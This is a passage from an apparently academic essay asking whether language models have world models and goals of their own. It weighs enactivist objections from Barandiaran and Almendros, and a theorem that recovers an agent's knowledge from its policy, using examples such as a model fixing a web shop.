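The two kinds of test also select for knowledge of different things. Pezzulo and colleagues say that every animal needs at least some knowledge of its own internal state, and of its movements or their effects. Most software tasks don't require a language model to know anything about the computer it runs on. The nearest equivalent to an animal's self-knowledge is probably knowing how much earlier text the harness will keep, which matters only in long tasks. A system trained on a wide range of tasks could therefore learn to model software very well while having almost no model of itself.

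These differences affect which parts of the world a system models, how accurately it models them, and whether the model stays up to date. Developers could reduce each difference through better tasks, heavier penalties or continued training, without needing a system that can die.

### Whose goals they are

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, also object that only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They argue that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, as a living cell is when it rebuilds its membrane. In their view, it must also generate its own norms and goals and be the source of its interactions with the world.

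A language model that repairs the web shop did not produce itself. It gets its goal from the owner and starts work when a request arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks with a purpose but has no purposes of its own. Sutton also complained that language models have no goals, but a reward for changing the world would meet his objection. On the enactive view, such a reward would still express the goals of the developers who chose it.

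A language model's own attempts change its weights during reinforcement learning, so Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model's activity doesn't affect it is open to dispute. They also acknowledge that if minds are a kind of information processing, it is hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT can be agents.

But the theorem about goals doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it uses only the agent's policy. If two agents had exactly the same policy but only one faced destruction for failing, an observer who gave them the diagnostic goals would recover the same transition probabilities from both. Having something at stake may still help to explain how an agent came to have its policy.

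An agent with its own goals can even fail to meet the theorem's condition, which requires it to pursue whatever goal it receives. A cat that ignores every request has a failure rate of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what the cat knows. A language model that does what its users ask is much more likely to meet the condition.

An enactivist could reply that the recovered probabilities mean something only to the observer. This reply has some force against Virgo and colleagues' theorem, in which the observer chooses the goal. They suggest that self-maintenance might be a less arbitrary goal, with the good set containing all the states in which the system still exists. An organism's goal would then come from the organism itself.

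A language model's goal comes from whoever sends the request. This affects whether we should call the goal the model's own, but matters much less to whether the model has a world model in the narrow sense. If the owner asks the model to fix free delivery in the morning and to remove it in the afternoon, the goal changes completely, but the same knowledge of how the code responds to edits is useful for both tasks.
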